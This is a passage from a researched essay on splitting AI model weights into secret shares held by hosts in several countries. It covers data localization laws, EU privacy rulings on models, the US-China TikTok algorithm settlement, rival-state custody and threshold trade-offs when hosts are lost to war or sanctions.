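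From mid-2013 to mid-2017 Apple received 176 requests from China and, by its own count, disclosed no account contents. In the United States it disclosed contents in response to 2,366 of 8,475 requests. The New York Times found that in about three years after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple reported giving the Chinese government contents in nine cases. Nine cases hardly amount to mass surveillance, but Apple's reports can't include data taken without a request to Apple.

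GCBD's terms now also include Advanced Data Protection, which Apple stopped offering to new British users in 2025. With this setting on, neither Apple nor GCBD has the customer's keys, except those for e-mail, contacts and calendars. A customer in Guiyang can therefore use a kind of encryption that a new customer in London can't, even though the Chinese data are on a state-owned company's servers.

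### Four kinds of localization duty

Apple's case involved one country's rules, but localization laws differ a good deal in what they allow a company to do abroad.

| Duty | A current law | What it covers | What may leave the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a local copy | Russia's personal data law | Russian citizens' personal data | Copies, after the company has first recorded the data in Russia |
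| Store only locally | The Indian central bank's 2018 direction on payment data | Full details of payments made in India | Data for processing, if the company deletes the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours |
| Send abroad only with permission | China's data security and personal information laws | "Important data" and large amounts of personal data | Data that have passed a government security assessment, with simpler procedures for smaller amounts |
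| Keep government workloads on national soil | US defence procurement rules for cloud services | Government data | Data on Defense Department premises abroad, or data whose storage abroad a contracting officer has approved in writing |

Russia tightened its rule in July 2025, so a company can no longer collect Russians' data in a foreign database and copy it to Russia later. India has enforced its direction against very large companies. In 2021 its central bank barred Mastercard from taking on new customers and kept the ban in place for eleven months.

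Since March 2024, a company in China must pass a security assessment if, within a year, it sends abroad the ordinary personal data of more than a million people or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. Chinese law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. An American company that kept a share of its model weights in China might welcome that protection against the US government, but it would also have to persuade the Chinese government to let the share out again.

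The American defence rules are strict about where data are stored, but location doesn't determine who can access the systems that hold them. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, with American "digital escorts" supervising them. The data stayed in the United States. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report.

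A duty to keep a local copy is the mildest of the four for ordinary business, because the company can still use the data anywhere, but it damages secret sharing as much as a ban on foreign storage does. If Russia required a complete copy of a model, its government would not need the five shares held elsewhere, and they would protect the model only from other governments.

An owner might try to comply by keeping only the encrypted file in the country and dividing the key among hosts abroad. This resembles what Apple did in China before 2018. It would satisfy a law that concerns only storage, but a government that wants to read the data is unlikely to accept it for long. Russia demanded that Telegram, a messaging service, hand over the keys to users' messages, and blocked it from 2018 to 2020 after it refused.

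### Europe's sovereign cloud

The European Union has no general law that requires companies to keep cloud data in Europe, and its plans mainly concern what public bodies buy. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million. The Commission scores bidders on matters such as who owns them, which foreign laws apply to them and how much they depend on foreign technology. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would set common EU rules for public purchasing, but it is not yet law in late 2026. A separate certification scheme for cloud security has been in preparation since 2019, and governments have argued for years over whether its highest level should require immunity from non-European law.

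France has gone further. Its SecNumCloud certificate limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent of a provider individually and 39 percent together. A 2024 law requires the state to use comparably protected services for particularly sensitive data.

Rules like these could help a model owner, because they favour hosts that an American court can't reach through a parent company. A duty to stay within the EU would also leave 27 countries to choose from, so the owner could put one share each in France, Germany, Finland, Spain and Poland. But the e-Evidence Regulation makes the EU close to a single state for criminal evidence.

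### When a localization law covers weights

None of the four laws mentions model weights. They cover personal, financial or government data, and a model's weights come mostly from training on public text. A localization law can still apply to weights in three main ways.

Laws that keep data in one country could cover model weights if the weights contain personal data or if the owner has tuned the model on restricted data. For example, if an Indian bank tunes a model on its customers' payments to detect fraud, and the model can then reproduce card numbers, India's central bank could reasonably treat the new weights as payment data. China could apply its category of "important data" even more broadly, because the category depends on the harm a leak might do to national security rather than on what the data describe.

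The third way is to sell to the state. An owner's general weights are probably not "government data" under the American defence rules, though a version tuned on military documents would be. The difference may not matter in practice, because a classified network has no open connection to hosts in Zurich and Singapore, so the supplier normally has to install the whole model inside it. The US government can then reach a complete copy, even if the owner has carefully divided its own copy across countries. An American owner that fears its own government would have to give up this customer or sell it a model the owner is willing to lose.

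### Hamburg and the European Data Protection Board

Laws on personal data could apply to nearly every large language model, since nearly all have learned from text about real people. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that these models store no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments called tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers, and in the authority's view no individual number relates to a person. Storing a model would therefore not be processing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The law would still apply to the training data and to what the model produces in use.

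The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must look at each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about people directly from it or get such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

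Researchers have repeatedly made language models reproduce training text word for word, and one early experiment recovered a real person's name, address and telephone number from GPT-2. The Hamburg authority is right that nobody can find a person's address by reading the weights, but if a short prompt reliably produces the address, it seems artificial to say the model doesn't contain it. Judges have split in a similar way over copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not a copy of the pictures used to train it.

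An owner should plan for the Board's view, because national authorities are likely to follow it and a model trained on much of the public internet will have trouble passing the Board's test. The consequences are manageable because the GDPR restricts transfers abroad but doesn't forbid them. The EU recognises the United Kingdom, Switzerland and, for commercial organisations, Canada as giving adequate protection, and it accepts American companies that have joined a special framework. It doesn't recognise Singapore, so a European branch that sent a share there would need an approved contract and would have to check whether Singapore's authorities could override it.

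### Is a single share regulated data?

Even if the weights contain personal data, one share looks like random numbers. Privacy lawyers have already faced this problem with MPC. *Multi-Regulation Computing* (2022) divides it into three questions: whether the encoded data are still personal data, whether running MPC discloses them to anyone, and who is liable if something goes wrong. It argues that lawyers have reason to hesitate, because MPC's technical guarantees don't by themselves establish that a company is complying with the law.

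The EU Court of Justice has since partly answered the first question. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the court held that the data remained personal for the SRB, but that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people.

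A host with one share knows far less than Deloitte did, since Deloitte could read the comments. With a threshold of three, the host learns nothing unless two other hosts break their contracts, so its share is probably not personal data in its hands. This conclusion changes if one cloud company runs the machines of three hosts, because that company could rebuild the weights alone. If the owner can recall the shares, they remain personal data for the owner, which still has duties to the people concerned.

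The ruling also bears on the second question. The court held that the SRB had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments before sending them, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. An owner might likewise have to name its hosts in a privacy notice, and any government could then learn who holds the shares. No court has yet applied the ruling to secret shares, though World's dispute over its iris codes may lead to such a decision.

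In June 2021 guidance on sending data to states with intrusive surveillance, the European Data Protection Board accepted split processing, which spreads shares of the data across countries, as an effective protection under certain conditions. The recipients must be in different jurisdictions, and none of them can be able to reconstruct any of the data alone. There must be no evidence that the authorities in those jurisdictions work together in a way that would give them all the pieces, and no single country's authorities can have the power to obtain the data from every recipient.

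These conditions come close to a legal definition of reach. The example layout fails them outright if the owner can recall the shares. Even if the owner can't, the three hosts in Five Eyes countries together hold enough shares to meet the threshold, so a careful regulator would probably ask the owner to replace at least one of them.

### Whose law governs a leak

The third question, liability, also depends on which country's law applies. If the weights leak and people whose data were in them sue, courts in both the EU and Japan usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. Okamura, Yatsunami and colleagues (2026), in *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations*, argue that secret sharing makes that place very hard to find. An investigator may trace the attack to one host through its logs, but every other host remains a possible source of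 the leak. In the example layout, an attacker needs three shares, so even a perfect investigation would find at least three places, with no obvious reason to choose one over the others.

Okamura and colleagues propose using the contract to determine which country's law applies. If a customer's contract with a service names Japanese law, a court should normally apply Japanese law to a negligence claim as well, using the exceptions that EU and Japanese law already make for closely connected contracts. The same would apply to contracts between an owner and its hosts. This makes disputes more predictable, but it doesn't help a person who has no contract with the host. Okamura and colleagues leave open whether a chain of contracts could help such a person.

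A contract can choose the governing law only for private claims like these. Even if an owner and its five hosts all agree on Swiss law, a Singaporean court can still order the Singaporean host, under Singaporean law, to hand over its share. Companies also can't use a contract to avoid localization duties.

### The American rule that ignores encryption

The US rule on bulk sensitive data, which the Justice Department has applied since April 2025, differs from the EU court's approach. It restricts deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. The thresholds range from more than 100 people for genetic data to more than 10,000 for health records and more than 100,000 for ordinary identifiers. The rule applies even if the company has encrypted the data or removed the names, so an owner can't rely on the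 argument that the host sees only noise.

The rule bans some deals outright, such as selling the data, but allows others, including many storage contracts, if the company meets federal security requirements. Encryption and other privacy technologies can help meet those requirements.

The Justice Department also gives the example of a chatbot trained on bulk health data that can reproduce those data when asked. Selling people in China access to the chatbot would break the rule if the seller knew or should have known that it could do this. By the same reasoning, sending such a model's weights to a Chinese host would be at least as risky. None of the five countries in the example layout is on the list, but a Singaporean host would fall under the rule if Chinese companies owned half of it.

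### One mandate, five shares

If a country requires the owner to keep every part of a model on its soil, the owner can still divide the model among five hosts there, with a threshold of three. This protects the model from a thief or a dishonest host, but the same courts have jurisdiction over all five hosts. The table assumes that the local hosts are independent and that the owner can't recall its shares. It doesn't account for cooperation between allied countries.

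| Arrangement | The most that one state can compel alone | States that can rebuild the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Example layout | 1 share of 5 | 0 |
| All five hosts in one country | 5 shares of 5 | 1 |
| Example layout plus a complete copy under a local-copy law | The complete copy | 1 |
| A separate set of five hosts in each of four countries | 5 shares of 5 | 4 |

The last row is the likely result if the owner wants to sell in four countries that each require local storage. The owner makes four sets of shares, twenty in all. If each set uses new random numbers, shares from different countries can't be combined, but no government needs shares from abroad because each has a full set within its borders.

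Here, each additional country makes the model less safe. If each of the four governments independently had a 10 percent chance of using its power (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Apple could limit the damage in China by giving Chinese customers separate keys, so that opening their accounts exposed nobody else's. A model owner can't do this, because the weights in all four countries are the same. Tuning each copy for its local market would barely help, since a tuned model keeps nearly all the abilities of the original.

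The owner could instead serve such countries from abroad where the law allows it, or install a weaker model there and keep the shares of its best model spread across other countries. Otherwise it has to give up customers whose governments insist on a full local copy.

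## TikTok's algorithm: custody between rival states

An American owner that fears its own government could expect China to be the host that most firmly refuses that government's demands for a share. Beijing and Washington would almost certainly not give each other their shares. But the owner has little reason to trust a Chinese host, and American export rules could block the delivery. The hostility that keeps two governments from pooling their shares also makes an owner unwilling or unable to place shares with both.

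No developer is known to have divided a frontier model between rival states. The closest case is TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which includes trained models and chooses the next video for each user. China and the United States both claimed control of it for more than five years. In January 2026 they settled by putting the American version under American custody, without dividing the algorithm.

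### Two governments claim one algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok, then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On 28 August China published a new catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. According to the law firm White & Case, a key part of the catalogue restricts technology for "personalized information recommendation services". Caixin Global (2020) counted 23 new items that needed government approval and found two that appeared to cover ByteDance's algorithms.

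China's commerce ministry denied that the list targeted any particular company, according to *China* (2020), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, but the timing makes this hard to believe. A day after the list came out, the state news agency Xinhua ran an interview in which the trade scholar Cui Fan said ByteDance should apply for a licence if it planned to export such technology (Gulf News).

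The catalogue gave China a say in any sale. Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that selling a business to a foreign buyer may count as exporting its technology, and that the seller must apply for permission before substantive negotiations begin. The government can therefore stop a deal before the two sides have agreed on anything.

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to divest TikTok's American operations or lose the app stores and hosting companies that distribute the app. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, sets out two conditions for the divestiture. Foreign-adversary owners had to hold less than 20 percent of the American business, and that business could have no operational relationship with ByteDance. The law specifically ruled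 out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

ByteDance could not hand over the algorithm to satisfy the American law unless China allowed the export. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025. The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West* recounts that Trump, back in office, delayed enforcement for seventy-five days. He then kept extending the delay while the governments negotiated.

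### A copy for each side

Talks in Madrid in September 2025 produced the outline of a deal. According to CGTN (2025), Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the two sides had reached a basic consensus on licensing the algorithm and on the "entrusted operation" of American users' data. China would still examine and approve the export. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic research group, cites an Asian investor who told the Financial Times that Beijing's bottom line was a "licensing deal".

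ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent of TikTok's new American joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX have 15 percent each. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's American cloud and review the source code. The announcement doesn't mention a licence, but Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis says that ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture. Trump thanked President Xi for approving the deal, according to PetaPixel's *TikTok Secures Its US Future by Creating New Joint Venture* (2026).

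The arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier (Fortune, 2026), except that ByteDance would have remained the owner. The executive branch is now satisfied with the arrangement. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel in accepting that ByteDance's staff and systems can't directly retrieve data from the American environment. In August 2026, the White House budget office let federal employees use TikTok on government devices again (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

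Senator Edward Markey argues that the licence is the kind of continuing relationship Congress prohibited. In a letter to the venture, Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would keep monitoring it, and whether the retraining covered the whole system. He doubts that code review can find manipulation. TikTok's algorithms have an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle reportedly expected a review to take three years. If ByteDance sent a malicious change labelled as an urgent security fix, the venture would have to install it unreviewed or risk leaving its users exposed.

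MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), a French summary of a Politico investigation, reports that American staff still use ByteDance's messaging tool to work with foreign colleagues. The investigation presented no evidence that Chinese authorities read Americans' data or control what Americans see. *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* (Leerssen, 2026) explains that key terms of the deal remain secret, so outsiders can't determine whether it complies with the law.

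ByteDance has its own algorithm and the joint venture has a version that runs in the United States. Neither needs a piece from the other to run its version, so this is not shared custody, even if every safeguard works. ByteDance may still have influence through updates and the licence, but the American government can get access to the whole American version with an order to Oracle or the venture. This arrangement would not help an owner that wanted to keep a model from both the Chinese and American governments.

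Neither government seems to have asked for shared custody, so the TikTok case doesn't show that rivals can never agree to it. The United States wanted to remove Chinese control, and China wanted ByteDance to keep the technology. A licensed copy came close enough to satisfying both. Other governments may now want the same. In November 2026 Germany and Austria announced that they were trying to arrange the purchase of TikTok's European business, a plan the company called "nonsense". Leerssen expects that such a deal would also need China's approval. If it went through on similar terms, another complete version of the algorithm would come under the courts of a different jurisdiction.

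### What China could do with one share

Suppose the owner replaces the Canadian host in the example layout with a Chinese one. The Five Eyes allies can then reach two shares instead of three. The Chinese government can get one share by ordering the new host to hand it over. It learns nothing about the weights from that share alone, but it now needs only two more.

Suppose China has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of stealing a share from any host it can't order to hand one over, independently for each host. Without a Chinese host, its chance of getting at least three of the five shares is about 0.9 percent. With one, it needs at least two of the other four, and its chance is about 5.2 percent, roughly six times as high. An owner might still accept this risk if it thought the three allies were likely to act together, but it should not treat the Chinese share as harmless just because the share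 looks like noise.

The host could also return a false share. In the first section's example, the five shares of the secret 37 were 62, 97, 41, 96 and 60, modulo 101. If the third host returns 42 instead of 41, the first three shares give 38 instead of 37. An owner that collects all five shares can detect the false one because only the other four fall on one parabola. But two hosts that collude can mislead the owner by choosing false values that fall on a parabola with two of the honest shares, which makes the remaining honest host appear to be the liar.

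In MPC, the hosts can check each other with tags. They hold shares of a secret key that none of them knows, say 20, and for each secret they also hold shares of a tag, which is the secret multiplied by the key. The tag for 37 is 33, because 37 × 20 = 740, which is 33 modulo 101. A host that changes the secret to 38 must also change the tag to 53 to avoid detection. That means adding 20, which is the key, so the host has to guess it. A guess here succeeds once in 101 attempts, but real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless.

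Tags are practical when most of the hosts are honest. In 2018 the cryptographer Koji Chida and colleagues published a protocol in which the hosts do each multiplication once on the data and once on the tags, so it needs about twice the computation of a protocol that is secure only if every host follows the rules. Protocols that stay secure with a dishonest majority need far more. In many fast protocols, though, the hosts stop when they find a bad tag, and they may not learn who cheated. A Chinese host could therefore keep the model from answering, though it could not falsify the model's answers.

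A single host can block some computations on the shares by not responding. It can't stop the owner from rebuilding a stored model, because that takes only three of the five shares. But when the hosts multiply two shared numbers in the simplest way, as World's hosts do with iris codes, all five must respond. Each number is encoded as a parabola, and multiplying two parabolas gives a curve of the fourth degree, which takes five points to determine.

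The other four could work out the missing share and do the absent host's part themselves. They would then all know that share, so any two of them could rebuild the model, in effect lowering the threshold to two. Issuing fresh shares to a group that includes a replacement host would be safer, but for a large model this means sending terabytes while the service is on hold.

None of these checks hides the model's design. A host that takes part in the computation has to know which operations to perform and in what order, so it learns how many layers the model has, how wide they are and roughly how many weights there are. It also sees how many requests arrive and how long the answers are. Cryptographers can hide the design too, but the extra computation would be prohibitive for a frontier model. The owner can disguise the traffic by running fake requests, each of which takes about as much computation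 as a real one. A host that only stores a 32-byte piece of an encryption key learns none of this, so if an owner ever uses a rival state's host, it should be to store a piece of a key.

### How far owners will go

American developers are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its services to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. It said such companies can face legal demands to share data or help intelligence agencies. The rule applies to customers, but a developer that won't sell a Chinese-owned company in Singapore access to its model would be very unlikely to give that company a share of the weights.

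American developers and the US government have been more willing to work with the United Arab Emirates, on American terms. When the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US Commerce Department said American companies would run the data centres. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted. That November the department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

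Weights raise the same concern as chips. In 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that one way to protect the company's technology in the United Arab Emirates was to keep the chips and weights in a "vault within a vault", a separate area that few people could enter.

These terms protect the technology from China and the Emirates, but not from the United States, which can give orders to the American companies that run the sites. If an owner put a share there, its nominal host in Abu Dhabi might in effect be another American one.

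### Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates

A third state might refuse both rivals, but to take custody it would also need enough computing power and permission from the owner's government for the transfer.

Switzerland has sometimes refused even friendly governments. In 2022 it cited its neutrality in refusing to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. But it has also given way to American pressure. After the United States threatened UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, the Swiss government agreed to hand over data on about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court blocked the transfers in January 2010, but parliament approved the agreement that June and they went ahead. A frontier model might matter even more to the United States. No general American rule now stops an owner from sending weights to Switzerland. The country has one of Europe's most powerful public supercomputers, Alps, with more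 than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers use it, though, so a host running a popular commercial model would need its own machines.

Singapore keeps close ties with both rivals, which gives it a reason not to hand either one's secrets to the other. In 2025 a minister told parliament that the country had no duty to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using Singapore to evade them. This suggests it would decide requests under its own law rather than refuse them all. Its data centres have a combined capacity of more than 1.4 gigawatts, though scarce land and power led it to pause new ones from 2019 to 2022. Storing a share there is easy, but an independent host that runs computations also needs an American licence for advanced chips.

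The Emirates have the most room to grow, but their loyalties are the hardest to predict. In 2021 they halted work on a suspected Chinese military site near Abu Dhabi after American warnings, and weeks later suspended talks on buying American fighter jets because they disliked the conditions. G42 had Chinese suppliers and investments but began cutting those ties to win American technology. The Emirates already have a small role in the TikTok settlement, since MGX, which G42 helped found, has a seat on the joint venture's board and its security committee. Both rivals accepted an Emirati investor, but the algorithm stayed in the United States. Data centres in the Gulf also face a risk of attack that those in Zurich do not.

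Switzerland is the best of the three for storing a share, though its refusal isn't certain. The options for live computation are worse because the United States has the most say over the places with the most advanced chips. Moving the Canadian share to the Emirates would leave the Five Eyes one share short only if it were hosted outside the American-run data centres.

### A bank for dangerous models

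Joint international custody would make the rival a partner. However, the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are the United States and eight of its allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts with a project of the United States and its allies, but adds agreements with adversaries in a last phase. He argues that such a project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. Countries would have a reason to join because members would get access to advanced chips. Members could realistically withhold these chips from outsiders because the supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, with only one to three companies at many steps.

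Divided weights could strengthen that case. If each rival held a share but neither had enough to run the model alone, each would know the other couldn't use it unilaterally. Each would also have less reason to steal the model for fear that the other would steal it first. A promise between governments can't provide that assurance, and neither can a vault in one country, because that country could open it.

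Nuclear diplomacy has a precedent for this. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments hand over some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, whose "bank" could be "essentially immune to surprise seizure". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now owns a modest version, a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. Russia and China, which border Kazakhstan, both agreed to let the fuel cross their territory. The IAEA's director general decides whether a country qualifies, under rules the agency's board approved in advance, so no single government can block a sale.

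Uranium is easier to lend than a model because inspectors can weigh it and a reactor uses it up. A country that withdraws a model's weights can secretly copy them and keep the copy. A bank of weights would therefore have to sell the model's outputs, which multi-party computation (MPC) would allow, and never release the weights to a member.

A harder problem is that a state able to withhold a share may hold a veto. If two rivals hold all the shares and neither can rebuild the model alone, each needs the other's consent. This requirement protects the model but also gives each state a veto, and no choice of threshold can keep the protection while removing the veto. Either government could lock the model during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs and demand concessions for unlocking it. China used its export catalogue in much the same way when it insisted that transferring TikTok's algorithm required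 a licence.

Some states might not join without a veto. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take charge of all dangerous atomic work, and insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. If both sides consider a model too dangerous to use, they may want a veto, since the worst result is that the model stays locked. A veto is much more damaging when hospitals or companies use the model every day.

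Neutral hosts can remove either rival's veto over rebuilding a stored model. Suppose the model is split into seven shares, any four of which can rebuild it. The United States and an ally hold one each, China and a partner hold one each, and Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates hold the other three. Each rival pair needs two of the neutral states to rebuild the model without the other pair. If one pair refuses to take part, the remaining five shares are still enough. The three neutral states can't rebuild the model by themselves.

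The United States and China each regain a veto when the model is run, because the simple method of multiplication needs all seven hosts when the threshold is four. Two more neutral hosts would let the service survive the loss of either country's pair, but the five neutral states could then rebuild the model without the United States or China, which neither rival is likely to accept.

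## Gulf data centres and Amsterdam Trade Bank: losing hosts to war and sanctions

A rival state can lock a model by withholding its share, but a willing host can also lose its share or the means to send it. In March 2026 Iranian drones disabled Amazon data centres in two Gulf states, and some of the data stored there was permanently lost. Four years earlier Amsterdam Trade Bank, a solvent Dutch bank, failed after American sanctions drove away its suppliers. An owner needs enough spare hosts to survive such losses, but raising the threshold of shares needed to reconstruct the model, which protects it better against governments, leaves fewer hosts to spare.

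### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, groups its data centres into regions. It divides each region into availability zones with separate buildings and power, so that a fire in one zone should not affect the others. AWS had one region in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain.

Iran attacked the Emirates and Bahrain from 1 March, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at a data centre in the Emirates. On 2 March it attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones had hit two buildings in the Emirates directly, and another had landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression caused more damage.

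Two of AWS's three Emirati zones failed at the same time, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. More than 109 AWS services stopped working or slowed, which disrupted several large banks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks.

AWS urged customers to move to other regions immediately and restore their data from backups kept there (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). In April Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).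 It was still repairing the other two Emirati zones and gave no date for their return. AWS said "most customers" had already resumed work elsewhere, but did not say how many had not.

An owner who had put the three shares of a two-of-three scheme in the three Emirati zones would have lost access on the first day. The owner might still get the model back if AWS can recover the data in both remaining zones. In Bahrain no threshold would have helped, because the damage made the whole region's data unrecoverable. Using both countries would have been only a little safer, since the same war reached them within hours. A treaty like Estonia's with Luxembourg would not have helped either, because it binds only the host government.

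### Ukraine's data abroad

Ukraine got its government data out of the country in time. Until early 2022, its rules largely kept that data on domestic servers, much like the localization laws described earlier. Parliament loosened the rules a week before the Russian invasion. Ministries then copied registers and other records to cloud data centres elsewhere in Europe, partly on suitcase-sized drives that Amazon sent in through Poland. Russia fired a missile at a government data centre early in the war, but the state's digital services kept running.

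Ukraine placed usable copies of its data with American companies, so losing one site mattered less when another had the same data. This is good evidence that spreading data across countries preserves access, though we can learn little from it about secrecy. A model owner that copied its weights in the same way would be just as safe from missiles, but each copy would give another government or thief a chance to get the whole model.

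### A solvent bank loses its suppliers

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) had about 23,000 private account holders. Alfa-Bank, Russia's largest private bank, owned 78 percent of it (Wessels, 2023, *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*). On 6 April 2022 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned both Alfa-Bank and ATB (U.S. Treasury, 2022). The EU had sanctioned ATB's ultimate Russian owners but not ATB itself.

Microsoft shut down ATB's e-mail and other Microsoft systems eight days later. Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw the bank's cloud storage, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, but the Dutch trade magazine Computable reports that Amazon also cut the bank off. A supplier that connected ATB to the European payment system stopped serving the bank too, and Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked ATB's accounts. On 22 April a court declared ATB bankrupt at the bank's own request. The loss of cloud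 services was only one cause, since a bank that can't make payments would probably fail even with working e-mail.

The bank's data stayed intact, but the trustees who took over could not read its files because Microsoft refused them access, arguing that granting it might break the sanctions. *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a summary of the case by the Dutch law firm VBK, says the judge thought Microsoft faced little risk. On 3 May he ordered the company to open the files within 48 hours or pay €10 million for each day of delay, up to €100 million. Amazon agreed without such a ruling to release the 44 terabytes it held.

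OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022) allowed the bank to be wound up, but the American government issued it only on 5 May, almost two weeks after ATB went bankrupt.

If ATB had been a host, its share would have been inaccessible for about three weeks, and after that only the trustees could have retrieved it. Under the Treasury's announcement, Americans may not provide services to a sanctioned company or receive services from it without permission, so an American owner would probably have needed a licence to get its share back.

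### The prosecutor's mailbox

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. An Associated Press report carried by PBS cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be largely true, because the staff meant one man's mailbox and Microsoft meant its services to the court as a whole. Neither account settles whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would not describe the circumstances, and the court declined to comment, according to heise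 online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly since concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which employees may use it. That interpretation might protect a host if Washington sanctioned one of its managers, but it would help much less if the host itself were sanctioned, as ATB was.

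Despite Microsoft's assurances, the court has backed up evidence and is switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, a German open-source package, though it was still using Microsoft products in 2026, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted there, expects that sanctions on the whole court would halt its work. Companies may also do more than sanctions require, because a violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. An owner should therefore ask a host which of its suppliers might stop serving it if the US sanctioned the host or its parent company.

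### Destroyed, cut off or seized

An owner who asks for its share and receives nothing may not be able to tell whether the host was bombed, the host was sanctioned, or the host's government seized the share. The cases differ in who has the share afterwards. The table shows what happens if the example layout loses one host, assuming the hostile state had no shares before.

| What happens to one host | Shares left to the owner | Further losses the model survives | Further shares the hostile state needs |
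|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed, with no copy left | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cut off by sanctions | 4, and the fifth may return | 1 | 3, or 2 if it can get the share from the host's cloud supplier |
| Seized by the host state | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Seizure is the worst of the three because it takes a share from the owner and gives it to a state.

In each case the surviving hosts can issue fresh shares to a group that includes a replacement. This restores the number of spare hosts and makes a seized share useless, provided at least three of the old hosts take part and they delete their old shares. They must finish before the owner loses two more hosts. ATB had eight days between the American listing and the loss of its Microsoft systems. Bahrain's second zone failed about a month after the first. Either interval would be long enough to move even terabytes of shares, but probably not to find a trustworthy host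 and negotiate a contract. The owner should therefore choose a reserve host in advance.

### What the threshold trades away

With a threshold of t among n hosts, the owner can lose n − t hosts and still rebuild the model, because t shares remain. Up to t − 1 hosts can pool their shares and learn nothing about the weights. The two numbers always add up to the same total:

(n − t) + (t − 1) = n − 1

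With five hosts, the total is four whatever the threshold. Only adding hosts increases it, and each new host is another place where a state can look for a share.

Suppose each host is up 99 percent of the time and failures are independent. A three-of-three scheme requires all three hosts, so it is available 0.99³ of the time, or 97.03 percent. A two-of-three scheme also works when exactly one host is down, which adds 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 2.94 percentage points, for a total of 99.97 percent. Over a year, the three-of-three scheme is unavailable for almost eleven days and the two-of-three scheme for less than three hours.

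The same calculation for five hosts gives:

| Threshold | Hosts the owner can lose | Hosts that can pool shares and learn nothing | Time a stored model is unavailable in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 1 | Under 2 seconds |
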